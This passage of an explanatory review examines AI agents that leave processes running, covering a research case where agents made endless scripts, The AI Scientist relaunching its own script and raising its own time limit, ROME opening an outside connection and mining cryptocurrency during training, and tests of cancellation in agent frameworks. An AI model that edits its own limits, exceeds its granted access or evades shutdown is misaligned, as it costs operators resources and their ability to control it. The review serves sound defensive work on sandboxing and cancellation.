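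There is evidence that Flux created a cron job with no stopping condition, but not that the job ran for long. Early in the study, cron jobs often failed to run until the team upgraded OpenClaw. The web version of the paper dates the upgrade to 10 February, two days after the relay, while the home page dates it to 8 February, the day of the relay. It is also unclear whether Flux's polling job was among those that the agents ended.

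### How much one case can show

Shapira and colleagues were looking for counterexamples, and a single one is enough to show that a vulnerability exists. They say they did not try to estimate how often agents fail, and they describe one run of each attempt. Both agents in the looping case used Kimi K2.5, so the case offers no evidence about the two Claude agents in the same study or about models released since.

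The researchers conclude that agents "readily" create endless processes in response to routine requests. They also report that the agents rarely set up cron jobs unless their owner told them to, and usually asked for detailed instructions even when the researchers had told them to act autonomously. These findings are compatible, because an agent that seldom starts a lasting process on its own initiative may still leave out a stopping condition when a request calls for such a process.

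A tester designed those requests to cause loops, so they were hardly routine. A better example comes from the agents' setup, when nobody was attacking them. The researchers told an agent something like "check your email and respond when appropriate", and it replied to the same emails over and over. No script was involved, but as in Ash's case, nothing specified when the work was finished. The researchers first told the agent to invent its own way of tracking replies, and eventually limited it to unread emails. Getting the instruction right took several days.

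A common objection to the study is that its setup was unrealistic. OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one user. Wired notes that, according to OpenClaw's security guidelines, letting agents communicate with several people is inherently insecure, although the software does not prevent it. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow these guidelines and describe the result as a "homebrewed" system. They also removed the default restrictions on tools.

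This objection applies more to the relay than to the scripts. The relay required two agents in a shared channel and an outsider who could give both of them orders. Ash's scripts required only a request to monitor a file, which an owner could make in a private chat. However, the default tool restrictions might have blocked the scripts or required the owner's approval for them.

*AI agents aren't going rogue, they're just bad at following instructions* (Boran, 2026), a published comment on the study, argues for a focus on guardrails over dystopian narratives. The first half of the title fits this case, since nothing in Ash's behaviour suggests a hidden aim. The second half fits less well, because Ash followed its instruction rather closely and the problem was that the instruction had no stopping point.

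Nobody seems to have published a replication of the looping case. The closest work is *OpenLife* (2026), which includes observations of six agents on a live Discord server. It counts a message as a reaction if somebody had written to the agent within the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. At first, almost all the agents' messages were reactions. As more agents joined, they reacted to each other more often, but spontaneous messages stayed rare. This fits the relay, in which two agents that might never have started a conversation kept one going because each message prompted a reply. The counts cover only Discord messages, so a script like Ash's could run the whole time without appearing in them.

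## Two reports from developers: The AI Scientist and ROME

The tester who got Ash to write two endless scripts was trying to cause a loop, but two development teams have reported agents that started unwanted processes during ordinary work.

### The experiment that kept relaunching itself

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI and researchers at two universities released in August 2024, automates research in machine learning. It uses language models to come up with an idea, test it and write a paper about the results. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe how it runs experiments:

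1. People supply a small working experiment, such as a program that trains a language model on Shakespeare in a few minutes.
2. A coding assistant called Aider edits the program to test the idea.
3. The harness runs the program. If it crashes or takes too long, the harness returns the error to Aider, which can fix the code and try again up to four times.
4. Aider takes notes on the results and plans the next experiment, up to a total of five.

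*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the system, gives a time limit of two hours. If that limit applies to each attempt, the harness starts at most 25 runs for each idea, lasting at most 50 hours in total.

In one case, the system added code to the experiment file to make the file launch itself again. Each run started another, so the number of Python processes grew uncontrollably until a person had to intervene.

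*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the edit, which used the Python command `os.system`. This command normally waits for the program it starts to finish, so every old copy stays open while the new one runs. If each copy worked for five minutes before launching the next, 24 would be open after two hours. If each copy launched the next one before doing any work, hundreds could be open within minutes. The harness would have started only one of them, so the rest would not have counted toward the limits on attempts and experiments.

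Lu and colleagues don't report how long the copies ran or whether the agent's loop had already ended. If the timeout killed only the first process, the others could have kept running as orphan processes, like the npm server that held port 3000. The developers' later account, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, describes the script as "endlessly calling itself and crashing" and doesn't mention anyone intervening. Both accounts could be true if somebody had to clean up after the crash.

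### Edited time limits and a full disk

When some other experiments ran over the time limit, the system tried to raise the limit instead of making the code faster. One edit changed the limit from two hours to four. If this had worked for every run, the maximum total runtime would have risen from 50 hours to 100. The relaunching script, by contrast, had no maximum runtime because nothing limited the number of copies.

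An edit like this can work only if the model can change the file that sets the limit. In the released code, the harness enforces the timeout from a separate file that isn't among those Aider is given to edit. The published edit changes a timer inside the experiment file, so it may come from an earlier version of the code.

In another run, the system saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model it was training, after every update. The checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte. Even a small model can produce this much data, since 100,000 checkpoints of 10 MB each fill a terabyte. A time limit can stop the saving, but the files stay on the disk until someone deletes them.

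The system was supposed to edit the experiment file, although Sakana AI's description of it as "modifying and launching its own execution script" sounds like an attempt to escape. The model's stated reason for the relaunch was to start the next experiment automatically when the current one finished. The prompt mentioned a command that would run after each change but didn't make clear that the harness would run it, so the model may simply have been confused. The released prompts also contained no instruction to leave the time limit alone.

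### What the developers recommended and changed

Lu and colleagues blamed the incidents on "minimal direct sandboxing". A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. They recommended running the system in a container, a common type of sandbox, with limited storage and no internet access except to a database of scientific papers. The storage limit would have dealt with the full disk, but a container doesn't necessarily limit how many processes run inside it.

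Dharna and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original system, write that the code ran in a "controlled sandbox". The 2024 account is probably more reliable on this point, because it was written closer to the events and explains them by the lack of sandboxing.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes the next version, which no longer needs people to write the starting code. It explores a branching tree of experiments, partly because the first version's experiments had been short-sighted. Yamada and colleagues limit each experiment to one hour, but this doesn't cap the total, because several experiments run in parallel and the later stages continue until they use up their computing budget. A complete paper typically takes from several hours to more than 15.

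Restrictions can also prevent useful repairs. Lu and colleagues forgot to create a folder for results in one of their starting programs, and in every run that produced a paper, the system found and fixed the mistake. A system that could not edit the code freely might have failed every time.

Other teams have since built research agents with firmer limits. The harness in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) searches an experiment's code for commands that start other programs, including `os.system`, before running it. This would probably have caught the relaunching edit. The code then runs in a container without network access, by default for no more than five to ten minutes, and the harness removes the container afterwards. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes an agent that can adjust its own timeout, but only up to a fixed maximum. That seems a sensible response to the edited time limits, since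 some experiments need longer.

### ROME and the firewall alerts

ROME is an open-source agent model from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team published its technical report, *Let It Flow*, in December 2025. During part of its training, the model works on programming tasks in sandboxes, where it calls tools, receives the results and gets a reward if its solution passes all the tests.

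Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic involved attempts to reach the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker.

But the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code. They also found in the logs that the model had started the relevant calls.

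In the most striking case, the model opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone there bypass the firewall. The team also found that the model had mined cryptocurrency on the graphics processors used for training. The tasks neither asked for nor required these actions.

The team doesn't report how long any of these processes ran. Matching the traffic to episodes shows that the agent's actions had effects beyond its task, but doesn't establish that those effects outlasted the episode. A mining program might have stopped when the harness closed the sandbox, or it might have continued after the model's last decision. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a contained experiment in which agents started independent copies of themselves on other machines, but the researchers had built them to do that.

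The cause is also unclear. The team calls the incidents "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, meaning that the model learned these actions as a means to some other end. But the team's training method gives a positive reward only for passing all the tests, and the team says the mining didn't help with that. The team doesn't identify who controlled the outside computer or who would have received the money. Without those details, it is hard to rule out that the model was following instructions someone had planted in the code it was working on.

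In response, the team created tasks with hidden hazards, such as malicious files in a project, and examples of safe behaviour to train on. Axios' March 2026 news report, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, adds that the team tightened the model's restrictions. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to Axios' questions. The headline overstates the evidence, which shows unauthorized connections and mining but not an agent that kept operating outside the team's control.

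### Which limits counted the wrong thing

| System | Limit or control | What it covered | What it missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI Scientist | Five experiments, with up to five attempts at each | Runs that the harness started | Copies that the script started |
| The AI Scientist | Two-hour timeout | Clock time | Disk space, and possibly copies that outlasted the first process |
| ROME | Maximum context length | Text in one episode | Computing time and network traffic |
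| ROME | Firewall rules | Traffic from the training servers | Which episode had caused it |

The context length is the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. In ROME's training, the longest episodes ended when they reached this limit, so it worked much like a step limit. A mining program adds almost nothing to the text after the call that starts it.

ROME's training also discounted rewards by the number of decisions instead of elapsed time. The team divided each episode into chunks, most of which ended in a tool call, and measured delay in chunks, so a call that started an all-day program added the same delay as one that took a second.

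The sandboxes were supposed to have their own network rules, which the team describes as a way to limit the damage from misbehaving agents. The team doesn't say whether those rules were missing, too loose or bypassed when the traffic reached the firewall.

The firewall caught the problem because it monitored server activity, regardless of how many decisions the model had made. The team notes that the first warning did not come from training curves, the graphs that track a model's progress. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the relaunching script, but a computer filling up with processes is easy to notice. The developers later described the edits themselves as easy to spot. A script that used little computing power and made no unusual connections might have gone unnoticed in either project.

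### First-hand evidence without a rate

Both teams could examine their own code and logs, and outsiders would probably never have learned of these incidents if the developers hadn't reported them. The ROME account is also more credible because it was embarrassing to include in a report that promotes the team's sandbox software as secure. Sakana AI risked less embarrassment with its incidents, which it listed under the heading "Bloopers" as odd things the system did to improve its chance of success.

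Neither team gives a rate. The main results for The AI Scientist cover 616 ideas, and the relaunching happened in one run. Dividing one by 616 would be misleading because Lu and colleagues don't say whether that run was among those results or whether they searched all the others for similar edits. They published their logs, but at least one outside reader looked for the edits there and could not find them.

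The ROME team trained its model on more than a million recorded runs and mentions suspicious traffic only in "specific episodes", which could mean a few or several thousand. The team statistically analysed unsafe behaviour across its logs, but its account of the incident gives no counts or durations. It had the firewall's timestamps, so it could probably have reported at least how long the traffic lasted.

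## A test of cancellation and timeouts in six agent frameworks

The AI Scientist's timeout may have stopped only the first copy of its relaunching script. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested a simpler version of this problem under controlled conditions, checking whether a tool call already in progress still takes effect when somebody cancels the run or the run reaches a time limit.

Khan tested six open-source frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made harness code. Five are for Python: LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The sixth is LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph. In all six, at least one kind of tool call could take effect after a cancellation. The timeout results varied more. Khan also tested approval gates, which pause an action until a person allows it. In every framework with such a gate, another action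 in the same step could go ahead during the pause.

Several of these frameworks also have turn limits, which apply between turns, whereas a cancellation or timeout can arrive during a tool call.

### Probes without a model

Each test, or probe, is a small program that uses the real framework but no language model. A fixed script determines which tool runs, so a model's behaviour can't affect the result. The tool adds an entry to a log, and this entry represents an effect such as an email or a payment. Khan used the log to see when the effect occurred and compared this with what the caller, the program that started the run, had received by then.

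Khan defined two violations in advance:

- In a cancellation orphan, the caller sees that the run has ended, and the effect lands afterwards.
- In a timeout zombie, the caller gets a timeout error, and the effect lands afterwards.

Both definitions depend on when the framework notifies the caller, not on when the user pressed Stop. Suppose a tool spends five seconds preparing an invoice and then sends it, and the user cancels after two seconds. If the framework reports the cancellation immediately, sending the invoice three seconds later is a violation. If the framework doesn't report the cancellation until the six-second mark, sending the invoice isn't a violation, although the customer gets it either way.

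Khan ran the probes in at least three environments and got the same verdicts each time. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no time limit for a whole run in the versions tested, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. The timeout results for these two frameworks therefore apply to that external deadline, not to a built-in feature.

### Results for the six frameworks

| Framework | Cancellation, tool on a worker thread | Cancellation, asynchronous tool | Timeout |
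| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph | Effect lands | Tool stops | Effect lands |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Effect lands | No result | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Effect lands | Tool stops | Effect lands |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Effect lands | Tool stops | Asynchronous tools stop; the SDK refuses a timeout on other tools |
| CrewAI | Effect lands | No result | Effect lands, and only then does the caller get the error |
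| LangGraph.js | Doesn't apply | Effect lands | Effect lands |

The OpenAI Agents SDK has the safest response to a timeout it can't enforce. If a developer sets a timeout on a synchronous tool, the SDK raises an error during setup, before any invoice has gone out. But this check covers only timeouts. By default, the SDK still runs synchronous tools on worker threads, and cancelling the run doesn't stop them.

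CrewAI has a setting for maximum execution time, but the caller stays blocked past the deadline and gets the timeout error only after the tool has finished. Khan lists this as a separate kind of failure, not a timeout zombie, because the tool takes effect before the error arrives. The advantage over a zombie is that the tool is no longer running when the developer sees the error. The error is still misleading, because a developer who takes "timed out" to mean the invoice wasn't sent and tries again will send it twice.

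### Why a worker thread keeps going

Asynchronous Python programs use an event loop, a scheduler that switches between tasks on a single thread. A task runs until it reaches an `await` where it has to wait, and then the loop switches to another task. When a program cancels a waiting task, the loop raises an error inside the task at that `await`. If the invoice tool uses `await` for its five-second wait, cancelling it during the wait raises the error there, and the line that sends the invoice never runs.

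An ordinary synchronous function has no such points. If it ran on the event loop, it would hold up every other task until it finished, so frameworks usually move it to a worker thread, which runs separately while the task on the event loop waits for the result. Cancelling the run ends that wait, and the run appears cancelled to the caller. But Python has no safe general way to kill a thread from outside, so the function keeps running and sends the invoice.

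LlamaIndex has its own cancel command, `cancel_run`, which has the same limitation. It raises an error inside the workflow but doesn't reach a function on a worker thread.

In JavaScript, even asynchronous code can keep running after it is cancelled. A JavaScript program represents unfinished work as a promise, and no outside code can interrupt a promise. The usual way to cancel is an AbortSignal, an object that code can monitor for a request to stop. Khan found that LangGraph.js acknowledged the abort, but the tool's effect still occurred afterwards. LangChain's *TimeoutPolicy*, a reference page for LangGraph.js, also describes its timeouts as cooperative. If a node, the unit of work in a LangGraph program, ignores its signal and does blocking work, the framework can't interrupt it. The framework can only raise a timeout error and discard whatever the node tried to save.

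So cancellation can work for one tool and fail for another that does the same thing, depending on details an operator never sees, such as the programming language or whether the tool's function is declared `async`.

### LangGraph's timeout for single nodes

LangGraph also has a timeout for individual nodes, built in since version 1.2, which Khan's table doesn't cover. According to LangChain's *fault tolerance*, a guide to handling failures in LangGraph, the timeout works only on asynchronous nodes. LangGraph rejects a synchronous node with a timeout before the program runs, much as OpenAI's SDK does with synchronous tools that have a timeout.

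The guide then suggests a workaround: wrapping blocking calls in `asyncio.to_thread` inside an asynchronous node. This moves the call to a worker thread, which satisfies LangGraph's check but recreates the conditions in which Khan saw effects occur late. Khan doesn't report testing this exact combination, but the timeout relies on Python's ordinary cancellation, so the call would almost certainly keep running after the timeout expires.

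If a developer puts blocking code directly into an asynchronous node, the timeout can't fire until that code returns control to the event loop, as LangChain's *TimeoutPolicy* page for Python explains.

| How the node does its work | When the timeout fires | What happens to the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asynchronous code | On time | Stops |
| Blocking code on the event loop | Late | Runs until it gives back control |
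| Blocking code through `asyncio.to_thread` | On time | Probably continues |

In the third case, retries can cause the same action to happen several times. If a developer has set up retries, LangGraph by default tries again after a timeout and restarts the clock for each attempt. Suppose a payment takes 12 seconds on a worker thread, the timeout is 10 seconds and the node gets three attempts with no pause between them. The attempts start at 0, 10 and 20 seconds and time out at 10, 20 and 30. The payments go through at 12, 22 and 32 seconds, so the customer pays three times even though LangGraph reports a failure.

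LangGraph's saved state wouldn't show the mistake, because LangGraph discards what a failed attempt tried to write. LangChain warns that this doesn't undo payments or emails. It advises developers to send the payment company a key that stays the same across attempts, so the company can recognise duplicates. If no confirmation arrives, it advises them to treat the outcome as unknown and check with the company before doing anything else.

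The same uncertainty remains when a model continues after a cancelled run. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a set of design rules for harnesses, suggests giving the model different messages for a tool that did not run and one that did not finish. That would help, but a tool on a worker thread could finish a few seconds after the model is told it did not. The rules also require that no tool starts after a stop, and the project has tested this. The requirement is weaker than a guarantee of no effects after a stop, since a tool that is already running could still cause them.

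### Temporal and tools that check in

Khan also ran the same kinds of probe on Temporal, software for long business processes that have to survive crashes. Temporal records each completed unit of work, called an activity, so that a process can pick up where it left off. Khan switched off automatic retries so that they couldn't affect the results.

An activity in Temporal can send heartbeats, short messages reporting that it is still working. Heartbeats are also the only documented way for a running activity to receive a cancellation. Khan cancelled a blocking activity that sent no heartbeats, and its effect occurred after the caller had seen the cancellation. When the same activity sent heartbeats, it received the cancellation and the effect did not occur.

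This is good evidence that a synchronous tool can be stopped if its author gives it a way to check whether it should stop. The author has to put these checks in the right places. A tool that checks only before and after a ten-minute upload won't stop during the upload.

Temporal's timeouts were no better than those in the weaker frameworks. An activity that overran its deadline still took effect after the caller had received the timeout error, and Temporal's log recorded the activity as completed. Khan doesn't count these results as violations, because Temporal documents this behaviour and doesn't promise a hard stop.

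Developers can now combine Temporal with two of the frameworks. An example in Temporal's *LangGraph integration* runs a LangGraph node as an activity with a ten-second limit, and Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration* does the same with a tool. Both examples use the type of deadline that failed to stop overdue work in Khan's probe. A late result would do no harm in either, because one only returns a line of text and the other only looks up the weather, but a developer who replaced the weather lookup with a payment would need further protection.

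### Public reports of failed cancellations

Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers to see whether users had run into these failures. Khan found 13 direct reports of a stop or pause that didn't work as expected, but only two concern cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph program kept running after a cancellation. In the other, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or timed out.

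The LlamaIndex report doesn't quite match Khan's table, where a timeout in LlamaIndex produced no late effect. Khan doesn't discuss the difference. The user may have had a different version or kind of handler, but a developer who depends on LlamaIndex's timeout should probably test it with their own tools.

Most of the other reports about cancellation that Khan found are from people asking how to stop an agent at all. LangChain's forum has similar questions. In *How to cancel a run correct !!*, a user found that the stop command in their web page only disconnected the page, while the agent kept running on the server. In *How to propagate cancellation across multi-level LangGraph agents*, a user ran a supervisor agent, a subagent and a further subagent below it as separate services, and wanted a click on "cancel" to reach the lowest one. Both problems come from assuming that a stop at the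 top of a system reaches everything underneath, and neither involves worker threads.

Two reports are too few to show how common the failure is. Many users may never notice it, because the program indicates that the run has stopped and they may have no obvious reason to check.

### SoundGate, a check just before the effect

Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, doesn't try to stop the thread. It is a separate program that a tool has to ask for permission immediately before it does anything to the outside world:

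1. The tool submits the action, with an ID for the run and a key for the action.
2. SoundGate refuses if somebody has cancelled the run.
3. It also refuses if it has already released an action with the same run ID and key.
4. Otherwise it releases the action, unless the action needs a person's approval first, and the tool goes ahead.

In the invoice example, the thread would still spend five seconds preparing the invoice. But the user cancelled at second two, so SoundGate would block the send at second five. The third rule would also prevent the triple payment, as long as all three attempts used the same key.

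Khan added SoundGate to all six frameworks and repeated the scenarios that had failed. SoundGate blocked every late effect. In CrewAI the caller still had to wait past the deadline, because SoundGate doesn't control the framework's timing. Connecting a tool to SoundGate took 22 lines of code in Python and 42 in JavaScript. In a small trial on simulated customer-service tasks, SoundGate let through all 20 legitimate changes and typically delayed each by about one millisecond.

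All of this holds only if every action that affects the outside world goes through the gate, a condition security researchers call complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool can still act after a cancellation. Khan considers finding all such tools in a large project the main burden of using SoundGate.

The operating system can enforce part of the condition. Khan demonstrated two ways to make the Linux kernel block all network connections from a tool except those to SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error instead of sending the invoice. Khan also demonstrated the separate restrictions needed for changes to shared files and for messages to other programs on the same computer.

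SoundGate can't recall an action it has released. If it permits a payment at second one, a cancellation at second two comes too late, even if the bank doesn't process the payment until second twelve. SoundGate also can't block an action unless it is notified of the cancellation. If a framework times out and nothing notifies SoundGate, SoundGate still treats the run as active and will release the late action.

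### How much one late effect matters

Khan ranks late effects after cancellations and timeouts below the failures of approval gates, because each cancellation or timeout involves only one effect in progress. By comparison, a forgotten hourly job would run 720 times in a month.

Cancelling a run is still worthwhile because it prevents most of what the agent would have done next. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) planted faults in seven multi-agent workflows and counted the harmful actions that were still preventable when an alert arrived. Only one of the 76 was already under way, and the rest would have come from work that had not yet begun.

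But one tool call can do more than one thing. Suppose a synchronous tool sends 5,000 emails in a loop and a user cancels after the first 100. The thread doesn't stop, so the other 4,900 go out too. SoundGate could block them if the tool asked for permission before each email, but not if it asked once for the whole batch. A tool could also create a cron job with no end date a second after the user cancels the run and sees that it has stopped.

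Khan didn't measure how often any of this happens in practice. The probes show what a framework allows when a cancellation arrives at a bad moment, and most tool calls may be too short for that to happen often. Khan also couldn't test hosted platforms, which run the agent on a company's own servers, where outsiders can't insert probes.

The results are for particular versions from mid-2026, so later ones may behave differently. Zhan and colleagues reviewed the documentation and code of several newer releases in November and found little sign of a general fix. In version 0.24.0 of OpenAI's SDK, a cancellation still doesn't stop synchronous tools. CrewAI 1.15.28 has no cancel command, so a developer has to cancel the surrounding program's call, as Khan presumably did. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools, a tool's server may ignore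 a cancellation and "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

Zhan and colleagues found that stopping work in progress was mostly cooperative, and that only killing a process forced work to stop. AutoGen, an older Microsoft framework, can stop code written by the model by killing the separate process that runs it. Its synchronous tools, like those in Khan's probes, run until they finish.

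## Ways to end everything an agent has started

The harness can kill a process only after finding it, and an agent may have started dozens in several places. Limiting the agent's steps doesn't help with this, so the limit has to apply to which processes can survive the episode, how long they can run without renewal, or how long they have permission to act.

### Killing everything on one machine

The npm server described earlier kept port 3000 because the harness killed only the shell that had started it. Unix systems can put related processes in a process group, and one kill command can signal the whole group. If the harness had started the shell in its own group, npm and the server would normally have joined it, and all three would have stopped together. But a process can leave its group, as a server started with `setsid` does, and the signal then misses it.

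Control groups, a feature of the Linux kernel, are harder to leave. A new process starts in its parent's control group, and `setsid` doesn't change that. Moving to another control group requires write access to certain kernel files, and a well-configured sandbox blocks that access. Brauner (2021), in *docs/cgroup*, describes the file `cgroup.kill`. When a harness writes 1 to this file, the kernel kills every process in the control group and in any groups nested below it.

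Killing a whole control group works even on programs that start copies of themselves, like The AI Scientist's relaunching script. A harness that listed the copies and killed them one by one could miss any that started after it made the list. According to Brauner, the kernel marks the group before killing it, and also kills any process that starts in the group while it is marked.

Destroying a container is even more thorough. A container usually has its own process numbering, which starts at 1. According to the Linux manual's *pid_namespaces(7)*, process 1 normally adopts any orphaned processes inside the container. When process 1 ends, the kernel kills all the others and doesn't allow new ones to start in the container. Any cron daemon running inside the container stops too.

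Here is what each method would do to five things an agent might start from inside a container:

| What the agent started | Kill the process group | Kill the control group | Destroy the container and its disk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary server | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| A server started with `setsid` | Keeps running | Stops | Stops |
| A nightly job in the container's cron list | Stays scheduled | Stays scheduled, unless cron is in the group | Gone |
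| A website on another server | Keeps running | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| A scheduled task in a cloud service | Stays scheduled | Stays scheduled | Stays scheduled |

The container column applies to an agent that can't control anything outside its container. An agent with access to the software that manages containers can start a second container next to its own.

A forced kill gives programs no chance to save their work or delete temporary files. A harness can first send them a request to exit, wait a few seconds, and then kill any that are still running.

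### Structured concurrency: no child outlives its block

Structured concurrency is the rule that no child task may outlive the block of code that started it, so there are no leftover tasks to kill once the block ends. *Structured concurrency & Go* credits the programmer Martin Sustrik with coining the term.

Nathaniel J. Smith's *Notes on structured concurrency* (2018) compares starting a background task to `goto`, an old command that let a program jump to any other line. Programmers largely gave up `goto` because they couldn't tell where a function might jump without reading all its code. Background tasks cause a similar problem, since a function can return while a task it started is still running. Frontside (2026) makes the same complaint about JavaScript, whose programmers have learned to tolerate work that outlives the scope that started it.

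Smith's Python library, Trio, enforces the rule with a block called a nursery:

1. The parent task opens a nursery. It can't start any child tasks without one.
2. It starts the children inside the nursery.
3. When the parent reaches the end of the block, it waits there until every child has finished.
4. If a child fails, Trio cancels the other children, waits for them to stop, and then passes the error to the parent.

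A cancelled task keeps running until its next checkpoint, a point where Trio can interrupt it, and then runs its cleanup code. The nursery waits until the cleanup finishes. In Khan's invoice example, a nursery that waited for the worker thread would not have reported the run as over until the thread had sent the invoice.

If a harness treated each episode as a nursery, the agent couldn't finish until its test watcher exited. The watcher never exits by itself, so the episode would hang. That would be annoying, but the user would notice within minutes instead of finding an occupied port the next morning. A nursery keeps a child from outliving its parent but doesn't limit how long either can run, so the harness would also need a timeout for the whole episode.

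A Trio nursery covers only Trio tasks. If a task runs a shell command that launches a detached server, Trio counts the task as finished once the command returns, even though the server is still running. The same happens if the task creates a scheduled job through a cloud service.

### Leases and expiry by default

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder certain rights over something for a limited time. Because a lease expires on its own, it doesn't depend on someone remembering to send a stop command or on that command reaching the process.

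They designed leases for workstations that kept copies of files from a central server. In their example, a workstation runs a typesetting program and receives a 10-second lease on the program's file. If it needs the file again five seconds later, it can use its copy without checking with the server. After the lease expires, it has to check with the server before using the copy again.

Suppose somebody installs a new version of the program. The server requests approval from every leaseholder before it changes the file. If one workstation has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits until that workstation's lease expires and then changes the file without its approval. If the server itself crashes and loses its list of leaseholders, it only needs to have saved the length of the longest lease it ever granted. After restarting, it waits that long so that every earlier lease expires.

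Short leases also added little load to the server. In Gray and Cheriton's model of their file system, a 10-second lease cut the traffic from checking files to 10% of what it would be without leases, and total server load was within 5% of what it would be with leases that never expired.

The hourly job from earlier, with its 20 steps per run, could have a one-day lease. Each morning at nine, the user confirms that the job is still useful, and the scheduler refuses to start a run without a valid lease. One day the user changes jobs and stops renewing. The job runs at most 24 more times after the last renewal, using up to 24 × 20 = 480 steps. Without a lease, it would use up to 14,400 steps in the first 30 days and then continue. The length of the lease determines both how much an abandoned job can do and how often someone has to renew it:

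| Lease | Most runs after the last renewal | Most steps | Renewals in 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hour | 1 | 20 | 720 |
| One day | 24 | 480 | 30 |
| Seven days | 168 | 3,360 | About 4 |
| 30 days | 720 | 14,400 | 1 |

A one-hour lease would be pointless for this job, since renewing it would be as much trouble as starting every run by hand. With a daily lease, people may come to renew it without thinking. Seven days seems about right for a routine test run.

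The lease has to be stored where the job can't change it. Cron has no built-in leases, so a developer might add a date check to the job's script, but an agent that can edit the script can delete the check. Putting the expiry on something the job needs, such as its database password, would be safer. Cron would still start the job every hour after the password expired, but the job couldn't change the database.

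The renewal also has to come from someone who still wants the job to run. If the job renews its own lease, each renewal shows only that the job is still running.

Anything a job starts needs to expire at the same time as the job itself. If each new job got its own 24-hour lease, a job could start a replacement just before its lease ran out, and the chain could continue forever. A run that starts a minute before the lease expires may also finish after it, unless something stops the run or checks the lease again before each action.

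Leases depend on clocks. Gray and Cheriton point out that a holder whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease after it has expired on the server. A one-day lease timed by a clock running 1% slow would last about 15 minutes too long. That hardly matters for a job that runs tests, but it could matter for one that makes payments.

### Abandoned sandboxes and absent owners

An expiry date has no effect unless a program enforces it. TanStack, which publishes open-source tools for JavaScript developers, offers software for running agents in sandboxes. An agent can keep working after the user closes the web page, so the developer can set a time limit for these abandoned runs. The example in TanStack's *Reaping & Retention* uses 30 minutes. A cleanup function compares the limit with the time since the user left, but it runs only if the developer schedules it. Without that schedule, an abandoned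 agent can keep using tokens and its sandbox "bills indefinitely".

The cleanup function, or sweep, works like this:

1. It lists the runs whose users have disconnected and takes up to 25 of them.
2. If a run is past the time limit, the sweep cancels it and destroys the sandbox.
3. For the others, it reads the end of the agent's log to see whether the agent has finished.
4. If the agent has finished, the sweep saves the conversation and destroys the sandbox. If the agent is still working, or the sweep can't tell, it leaves the run alone.

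With a sweep every five minutes, an abandoned agent could run for about 35 minutes instead of 30, or longer if more than 25 runs were waiting. Step 4 matters because an agent may finish its work after the user leaves, and without the sweep the conversation would be saved only if the user came back. Destroying every sandbox as soon as its user disconnected would lose that work.

If the sweep fails to destroy a sandbox, it doesn't try again, because it has already recorded the run as over. TanStack warns that the error in the sweep's results is the only notice the developer gets. A separate check of the hosting company's list of running sandboxes would probably catch any sandboxes left behind. The sweep is itself a scheduled job with no end date, so someone has to make sure it keeps running.

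In the podcast interview *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain worries about "set-it-and-forget-it" agents that keep going after whoever started them is "long gone". Somebody could prepay for ten years of computing, or spend $500 on a bot that harasses a particular person wherever they appear online, and then forget the grudge. A prepaid agent lacks the natural checkpoint of regular subscription payments, which can also be traced to the person paying.

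Zittrain takes his remedy from internet routing. Each packet of data carries a "time to live", which despite its name is a limit on the number of hops between routers. When a packet reaches the limit, a router drops it, so a badly configured network can't pass it around forever. An agent would similarly stop after a set number of steps and wait for a person to restart it.

This is a step limit, but a better one if the analogy holds. A packet's count doesn't reset at each router, so an agent's count would likewise carry over to its subagents and scheduled runs. They would all draw on one allowance, as they do under a budget for a whole tree of agents. The limit still wouldn't stop a script like Ash's, which makes no model decisions to count.

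Zittrain also suggests labels that identify traffic from agents and give a way to reach the person or program responsible. Like a car's license plate, the label wouldn't have to reveal the owner's name to everyone. To encourage people to use labels, the law could cap the liability of those who do. A label would help with a forgotten script on a distant server, where the main difficulty may be finding whom to ask.

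### A queued message that survives three kinds of stop

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) focuses on the permission behind an agent's work. Its central example shows why stopping the agent and cancelling its credentials isn't enough. The version below adds a hotel and two names.

Ana's agent is organizing a conference. It reserves 50 hotel rooms and puts a message in a queue, asking a worker program at another company to confirm the reservation. Then Ana changes her mind and does three things:

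1. She cancels the task, and the agent service acknowledges the cancellation.
2. She revokes the agent's access token.
3. She checks that the agent's process has exited.

An hour later, the worker reads the message and confirms the rooms. The queue had accepted the message before Ana cancelled, and the worker doesn't need her token. The three checks were correct but didn't cover the message.

Deleting the worker would prevent the booking, but the worker also handles requests from Ben, who hasn't cancelled anything. Zhu and Wang want to end everything that depends on Ana's permission without interrupting what Ben's permission supports. Their protocol works in five stages:

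1. **The cut.** A central ledger permanently records that Ana's permission has ended. From then on, nobody can use it to grant new permissions or extend old ones.
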